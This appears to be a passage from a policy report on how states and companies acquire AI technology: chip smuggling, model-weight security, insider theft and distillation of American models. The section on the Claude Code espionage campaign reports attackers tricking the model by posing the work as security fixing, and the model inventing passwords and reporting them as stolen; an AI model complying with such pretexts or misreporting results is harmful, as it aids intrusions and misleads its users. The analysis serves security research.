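Just Security notes that DeepSeek's reported cost of roughly $6 million was a fraction of what leading American laboratories spent. But the figure covers only the final training run of V3, and excludes the cost of the chips, staff and earlier experiments. American companies also accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, which would mean that clever engineering hadn't removed the need for better chips.

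### Open weights and rare earths

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. This suits a country short of chips because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Outside programmers find faults and build tools, and some later pay for other services. Free models also make it harder for American companies to earn back what they spend on training. Just Security counts this as harm to the United States when the models depend on distillation. But publishing one's own work is legal, and other developers trying to catch up have commonly done it, including Meta in the United States and Mistral in France.

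So far, China's six leading AI companies have only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

China can also retaliate openly. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks Ford ran out of magnets and had to stop production at a Chicago factory. China announced much broader limits in October and suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. The truce was still in place in November 2026, though the Associated Press called it fragile.

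The United States decided to allow H200 sales after these trade negotiations. Each approved Chinese company can reportedly buy up to 100,000 of the chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If this limit applies to all ten companies, they could buy up to a million in total, which is probably more than smugglers brought in through 2025. China may therefore have gained access to more chips by openly restricting its own exports than through years of smuggling, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales.

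### What friendly states do when they are behind

Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states are further behind in frontier AI than China, but they can buy what they need and mostly do so.

The European Union announced in 2025 that it would raise 200 billion euros for AI, including 20 billion for a few very large data centres. Much of that money is supposed to come from private investors. The same year, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, became the largest shareholder in Mistral. Japan has committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, a new chipmaker whose technology comes from IBM. Like SMIC, Rapidus is acquiring a leader's knowledge, but it has a licence. India set aside roughly $1.25 billion in 2024, mainly to rent chips to its researchers and start-ups at low prices.

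The Gulf states have more money, but to spend it they had to choose between the United States and China. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. A year later the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre site in Abu Dhabi that will use American chips.

The United States is itself behind in one important part of AI, chipmaking, where Taiwan leads. It responded with $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, including some for TSMC's plants in Arizona. This is a useful comparison with China because TSMC was willing to build in the United States.

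Companies from friendly countries also face accusations of theft. TSMC sued a former senior executive in 2025, claiming that he had probably taken secrets to Intel, which denies it. Taiwanese prosecutors charged several people with stealing TSMC's technology to benefit Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, and later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. These cases look like competition between companies, and there is no public sign that the American or Japanese government was involved. Many of the Chinese cases would also look like competition between companies if the companies had been Japanese.

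### Did smuggling replace investment?

At the prices in the Super Micro case, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion, and grey-market buyers often pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buying smuggled chips is therefore a form of investment in AI, and a company that trains its own models on them is still doing its own research. A spy who copies a design, by contrast, saves his country the cost of developing it.

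China's investment in chipmaking and research grew alongside smuggling. Companies in China spent about $28 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and about $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. In May 2024 the government set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two funds together. China's total spending on research and development rose from about 3.1 trillion yuan in 2022 to 3.6 trillion in 2024. Some of the equipment spending was stockpiling ahead of further bans, and state funds often waste money, but these totals show nothing like the fall in patenting that followed East Germany's industrial spying.

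Smuggled Nvidia chips could have replaced some domestic ones, which national totals would not show. Without them, Chinese AI companies might have bought more from Huawei and helped it improve sooner. Beijing seems to worry about this even when the imports are legal. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so China was turning away nearly as much computing power as smugglers had probably delivered through 2025.

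Chinese companies badly wanted Nvidia's H200 chips and looked for ways around both American and Chinese rules. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, and some chips came in through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than $35 billion worth of weaker Nvidia cards that they could buy legally. The Chinese government was restricting foreign technology, including the H200, to protect its own industry, which it would not have done if it had decided to replace its own effort with American technology.

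## Break-ins and the theft of model weights, 2023 to 2026

A company that steals a rival's model weights gets the finished result of training, whereas one that buys smuggled chips still has to train its own model. RAND, an American research institute, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are an attractive target because training is so expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. A thief who copied the weights would have had to pay only for the break-in.

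### A training run in one file

DeepSeek's V3 stores most of its 671 billion weights as one byte each, so the model takes up about 0.7 terabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. The best American models are probably larger. RAND estimated that GPT-4 takes up terabytes.

The size of the weights still gives the owner some protection. At a gigabit per second, copying V3 would take about an hour and a half. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to a megabit per second, it would take two months, giving the owner much more time to notice the theft. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the stricter standard described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

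The weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Few employees need to read them in full, so a company can keep them on locked-down servers that return only the model's answers. Many more people have to know a model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, and it is simple enough for an engineer to memorise.

### What the thief still lacks

A thief needs only a few chips to run a stolen model. A single server with eight H200 chips can run V3 for a small group of users. Chinese companies have far more, and Iran or North Korea could probably smuggle in a few servers. Using stolen weights therefore takes little absorptive capacity. Serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips, so a country with few chips could use a stolen model for hacking or weapons research much more easily than it could sell access to it.

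Stealing a model also doesn't give the thief the next one. A stolen copy of today's best released American model would put Chinese developers about four to nine months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and the benefit would fade as new models came out. The benefit would last longer if the stolen model were good enough to speed up AI research.

Unreleased models could be worth more to a thief than released ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model that it had no plans to release. A rival can't rent such a model or train on its answers, so theft is the only way to get it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that Chinese developers could use a stolen internal model to train smaller ones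 that need fewer chips, which would weaken the export controls.

To build the next model, a thief would need the developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates from language models of 2012 to 2023 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that learned methods 16 months ahead of its own would need only a quarter of the computing power for the same performance. China has between a fifth and a fifteenth of America's computing power, so such methods could be worth more to it than any single model. Because the methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, they are harder to protect than model weights. They are also harder to steal completely, since one engineer may know only part of what makes a training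 run work.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined five matching security levels. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to stop attackers of the third class but not the fourth.

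| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

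Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states, so the scale's top two levels are the least certain.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated buildings, government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel and communication as ways to protect methods at Levels 4 and 5. These measures would change how a company works and slow its research, so a company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to put them off.

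### How well protected are the laboratories now?

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the security reviews told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3. Security at that level should keep out criminals but not a determined state. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require them to.

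Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had described sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and had said that no frontier developer could stop them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most laboratories had just finished level 2 and were working on level 3. These are rough judgements, but none suggests that a leading laboratory could keep out a state that made its weights a priority.

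Anthropic reportedly requires several employees with separate keys to approve access to its most sensitive weights, according to QOSHE's *America’s Endangered AI* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs article. This makes it harder for one bribed or blackmailed employee to take the weights.

### Linwei Ding and other insiders

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involved methods and hardware designs, not weights. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. During that time he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying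 and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The jury found Ding guilty of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the theft conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

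Ding had applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai city government and said he wanted to help China build internationally competitive computing power. China's policies may have encouraged him without anybody in government asking him to steal. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The law it used covers anyone who benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the government did not have to show that the Chinese state was behind this theft.

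Other insider cases have no apparent link to a state. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few workers at outside contractors had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights, but the workers had access for several weeks before an outside tip alerted the company.

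### Break-ins at AI companies and attempts on their staff

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, more than a year later.

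Two later attempts may have involved a state. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described an email campaign aimed at fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The attackers used a program that researchers had earlier linked to Chinese speakers, but Proofpoint did not firmly attribute the campaign to anyone. That October OpenAI said a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees malicious emails, which its security systems had blocked.

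American investigators have much better evidence of Chinese state hacking in general. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military (Lee 2026, *Dark models*). The contractor's hackers had been active since 2018, and their targets included NASA, the US Senate and Department of Energy laboratories. Chinese intelligence has such wide interests that it would probably try to get into AI companies even if China were ahead in AI.

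### The espionage campaign run with Claude Code

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes how the hackers split the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping to fix security weaknesses. People supervised, but Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data.

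Some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign had been, because Claude sometimes made up passwords and data and reported them as stolen. The hackers also relied on ordinary, freely available hacking programs. The new element was the speed, which peaked at several operations a second.

The hackers probably had no stolen model of similar quality to Claude. They used Claude on Anthropic's servers, which let the company watch them and eventually shut them out. A group with its own copy of Claude's weights would have had no reason to take that risk. A Chinese agency could still have a stolen model of that quality that it does not share with every team of hackers.

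Chinese hackers have since begun to use Chinese models. According to Lee, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported in August 2026 that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. DeepSeek has weaker safeguards, and no American company can cut off a hacker who runs it on his own servers. As Chinese AI improved, the groups relied less on American tools but spied more. This fits the idea that states borrow the leader's tools when they are behind, but not the idea that they spy less as they catch up.

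Hackers from countries that are ahead use AI in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) finds that the method from the November campaign has spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. One of these attackers was a French-speaking criminal who sold stolen payment-card records.

### Has any state stolen frontier weights?

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one or two leaks of top models by early 2024, and neither involved a state or a break-in. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that performed almost as well as GPT-4.

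Some analysts think that China has already stolen model weights without being detected. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports that Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, wrote in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights. Gladstone AI published no proof of a particular theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that there is an even chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, and that the public would have heard about one in five such thefts by now. After hearing of none, they should lower their estimate only to

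(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

A state would also have good reasons to hide a stolen model. If a Chinese company sold access to one, customers would soon notice that it gave the same answers as the original, but an intelligence agency could use a stolen model privately for years.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is better evidence, at least about the companies themselves. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse six of them of collecting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since late 2024. A company with a stolen copy of a model could generate the text on its own chips, without paying for accounts or evading blocks. If the accusation is true, these companies probably didn't have the weights of the models they were copying.

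### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The clearest recent Russian case concerns AI for drones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group it links to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, had used Claude to attack more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. In this case a state with a weak AI industry did steal AI technology, but Russia was at war with Ukraine and would have wanted to understand the drones even if its AI industry had been strong.

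North Korea has its IT workers use false identities to take remote jobs at Western companies and send their pay home. In June 2025, American prosecutors described a case in which one such worker accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained export-controlled technical data. The scheme's main purpose is to earn money, and technology seems to be a bonus.

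In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three engineers in Silicon Valley with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. The secrets concerned the security of phone processors, and the prosecutors did not charge the engineers with spying for the Iranian government. According to the Foreign Affairs article, Iranian hackers have also tried to use OpenAI's models to write malicious software and deceptive emails, which is misuse of the models rather than theft.

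None of these cases involves frontier weights, even though theft is one of the few ways these countries could get a frontier model of their own. Some attempts may have failed or stayed secret. These countries may also see little point in trying, because China's open models make theft less valuable to every state that is further behind than China.

### American hacking of Chinese companies

The United States hacks Chinese technology companies too. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel used documents that former contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA) to report on an operation called Shotgiant. By 2009 the NSA had broken into the servers of the telecommunications company Huawei. It copied employees' email, including the chief executive's, and the secret source code of some products.

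The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to spy on other countries through the Huawei equipment they bought. The American government said that it did not pass what it collected to American companies. This differs from the theft of wind-turbine software for Sinovel, though outsiders can't easily check the government's claim. Huawei was overtaking its Western competitors in telecommunications equipment at the time, and the United States no longer had a major manufacturer in that field, but the spying was apparently not an attempt to catch up.

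China has made many accusations of its own. In 2022 it said that the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. In December 2024 China's national cyber-emergency centre accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute and a large technology company. When DeepSeek limited new registrations in January 2025, citing malicious attacks, a Chinese security company traced some of them to American internet addresses. This is weak evidence, since attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Most of these accusations depend on the word of the Chinese government or Chinese companies, whereas the evidence about Huawei comes from NSA files.

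American intelligence agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a newspaper report that RAND cites, so the United States is able and willing to hack. It has less reason to steal model weights from Chinese developers, because they publish many of their best ones. If American spies do leave those developers' weights alone, this may be why.

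## Copying models through their answers, 2024 to 2026

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A developer can distill a rival's model without its weights, by asking it questions as any customer can. In September 2026, three American agencies said distillation was the core of how leading Chinese companies develop AI. If they are right, it is the clearest modern case of copying a rival instead of developing independently.

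### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. Training adjusts the student to make

−Σ q(w) ln p(w)

as small as possible, where q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "rain" 70 percent and "snow" 25 percent, the student also learns that "snow" would have been a reasonable choice.

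Companies that sell access to a model generally don't reveal all these probabilities. A rival sees only the token w* that the teacher wrote, so the formula reduces to −ln p(w*). Training on that token makes the student more likely to write "rain", but gives it no information about "snow" unless the teacher writes "snow" on another occasion. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains that people mean this looser version when they say Chinese companies distil American models.

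The developer first collects prompts that cover the skills it wants. It sends them to the teacher model, preferably in a way that makes the teacher write out its reasoning, then discards the bad answers and trains the student model on the rest. Stanford researchers built Alpaca in 2023 from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens of text by an OpenAI model. OpenThoughts 3, a public training set from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The teacher can also grade these attempts.

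### Why some people call it theft

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and researchers outside those companies distil other people's models. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, describes training on text from stronger models as perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The large companies' terms of service have long banned customers from using answers to build competing models. American academics worried about this ban in 2022 and 2023 but mostly stopped in 2024, and no company had taken action against a small developer.

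Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts and middlemen to get it, in addition to breaking the terms of service. SCSP regards permission as the main difference between ordinary distillation and the kind it objects to. The lack of permission also makes the alleged copying a form of acquisition as this report uses the term, however the courts classify it.

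The law is unsettled. Several AI experts pointed out in July 2026 that a model's output isn't protected by copyright (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Just Security calls it a novel question whether a large collection of answers can be a trade secret, and says laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better because of the false accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation.

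### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new methods for getting around its own defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek employees had allegedly written programs to collect answers automatically and hidden where the requests came from by sending them through other companies' services.

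DeepSeek has denied part of this. It said it had trained the base version of V3, from which it made R1, only on web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models (Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*). DeepSeek's researchers also told the referees of a scientific paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models (Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). Both statements could be true even if OpenAI is right, because the first covers only the base model, before later training turned it into an assistant, and the second covers only reasoning examples.

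### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had collected even more exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that this was the largest such attack the company knew of.

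| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

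The Alibaba figures come to about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy ordinary customer might have. The pattern across accounts reveals the copying. Anthropic describes hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

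This evidence is fairly specific, though outsiders can't check it. The counts are less certain than the attribution because the middlemen mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some exchanges may also have been ordinary work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code to write and check their own software, which breaks Anthropic's rules on who may use Claude but isn't distillation.

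Lambert estimates that the exchanges in the February disclosure totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each. That is a lot for the later stages of training, since the comparable data set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. But nearly all of it went to MiniMax and Moonshot. DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the controversy, accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges, which Lambert thinks would have had a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

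### The September 2026 advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaints in 2026. In an April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of using networks of accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of these companies' strategy.

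The advisory lists which American models each company supposedly copied. It lists twelve for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but at least eight of those came out after the original R1. The agencies must therefore mean later updates to R1 and V3, which DeepSeek released under the same or similar names.

| Listed source | Released | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | V3, December 2024, and R1, January 2025 |
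| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 update, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The agencies also say this copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. Two more entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI has used and probably refer to versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

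The list therefore gives little support to the most politically important claim, that distillation explained the original R1. R1 caused alarm because it nearly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which isn't on the list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. But that cost was for the December 2024 version of V3, which could have used data from only a few of the listed models.

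Moonshot's list has similar problems. It has 18 entries, but "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which appears separately. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use. These mistakes make the advisory an unreliable guide to which American model helped which Chinese one. They don't mean the campaigns never happened, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

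### Did Kimi K3 copy Claude Fable 5?

The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had made the same accusation in July, a week after K3 came out. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," saying that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

Xian's dates omit that Fable 5 was available before July. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restrictions on the model to 12 June, when the US government briefly applied export controls to it and Anthropic cut off all customers' access to it. Moonshot could have collected answers before then and used them in the last stage of training. It would still have had only about a month before K3's release, with no access to Fable for most of that time.

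Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. K3 may well have learned from older Claude models, which the agencies say Moonshot had been using for about a year. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

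### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. This inference is weak because distillation is cheap. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range Claude models. At that price, even 400 billion tokens would have cost $6 million, a small fraction of the cost of a large training run, and the Chinese companies reportedly paid less by sharing subscriptions. A developer would therefore collect answers on a huge scale even if they improved its model only a little.

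Distilled answers are also a small part of a model's training data. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 37 times Lambert's higher estimate for everything in Anthropic's February disclosure. The comparison understates what distillation contributes, because a token of careful reasoning from Claude improves a model far more than a token of ordinary web text. But a model needs extensive pretraining before it can learn much from those answers.

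Timing is another reason for doubt. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly tripled between January and November 2025, while the copying that the agencies described spread to more companies. The gap might have widened further without the copying. The timing also fits the idea that companies copy more as they fall behind, although part of the apparent spread may come from American companies looking harder for it.

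Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it used to. It helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, and has no good examples of its own. After that, most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and generating those attempts uses most of the computing power. Chinese companies' published research shows that they are good at reinforcement learning. Lambert uses other companies' models to help build open models, so he has an interest in keeping the practice respectable, but his technical argument doesn't depend on that.

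Working out how to use the answers also takes research. A student model sometimes gets worse when it trains on a better model's answers, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. So distillation, like East Germany's industrial spying, seems to require absorptive capacity, meaning the expertise to use what is copied.

Distillation most directly replaces computing power. A developer with enough chips could generate and check practice material with its own models, while one short of chips can have an American company's servers do some of that work. Lambert notes that American researchers with small budgets use rented models for the same reason, and thinks getting around a ban on using a model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. Distillation would then be partly a response to the export controls, which fits contest theory better than the idea that Chinese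 companies have given up on research.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months of progress distillation provides. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch says it is part of the reason for them. Lambert doubts it is crucial to the later stages of training and says its effect would be hard to express as a time gap. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access would set some companies back temporarily and hurt independent ones most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

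On the evidence, distillation looks more like an important supplement to a lagging state's own AI development than the core of it. The best test would be to cut off access to the frontier models and see whether the gap grows. The American crackdown on distillation may provide such a test, but if the gap grows, it will be hard to separate the effect of the crackdown from that of the tighter chip rules of November 2026.

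### Beijing's part

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not accuse the government of ordering or paying for the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by China's leaders.

A day after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and said China's progress came from its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot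 and Z.ai did not immediately comment.

Whatever Beijing knew earlier, it now knows about the accusations and has taken the companies' side. If the accusations are true, Beijing is tolerating the copying, which is the weakest kind of state involvement and doesn't show a state strategy. Each company had good commercial reasons to copy Claude, and several of them compete fiercely with each other.

Beijing has also accused American companies of doing the same thing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry's statement repeats the accusation. It is partly true, since the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to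 use, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts.

### Can a copier overtake?

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." This would be nearly true of a company that only copied. It couldn't start until the leader had released a model, and by the time it had collected the model's answers and trained on them, the leader would have advanced further. It also couldn't copy models that the leader kept in-house.

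A student model can still become better than its teacher if the developer keeps only the teacher's correct answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of maths problem 60 percent of the time. If the developer asks for four answers to each problem, up to 97 percent of the problems will have at least one correct answer (1 − 0.4⁴). The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, but the student would still learn from better work than the teacher usually produces. This works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

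A student model can also learn from several teacher models, such as coding from one and writing from another. The agencies say that Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each American model. Reinforcement learning can then make the student better than all of its teachers. Lambert points out that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models was once better than its larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

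To overtake its rivals in every area, a company would need to do much more of its own work and probably have more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most important advances, such as reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power, while companies with less tend to reproduce others' advances. Bessent's "never" is too strong, but a Chinese company would have to pull ahead by means other than distillation. Once ahead, it would lose most of the benefit of copying because it would have no better model to learn from.

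### What the copied companies do in return

The simplest defence is to show users less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from the start. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning but stopped, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Customers lost a useful way to check how the model reached its answer.

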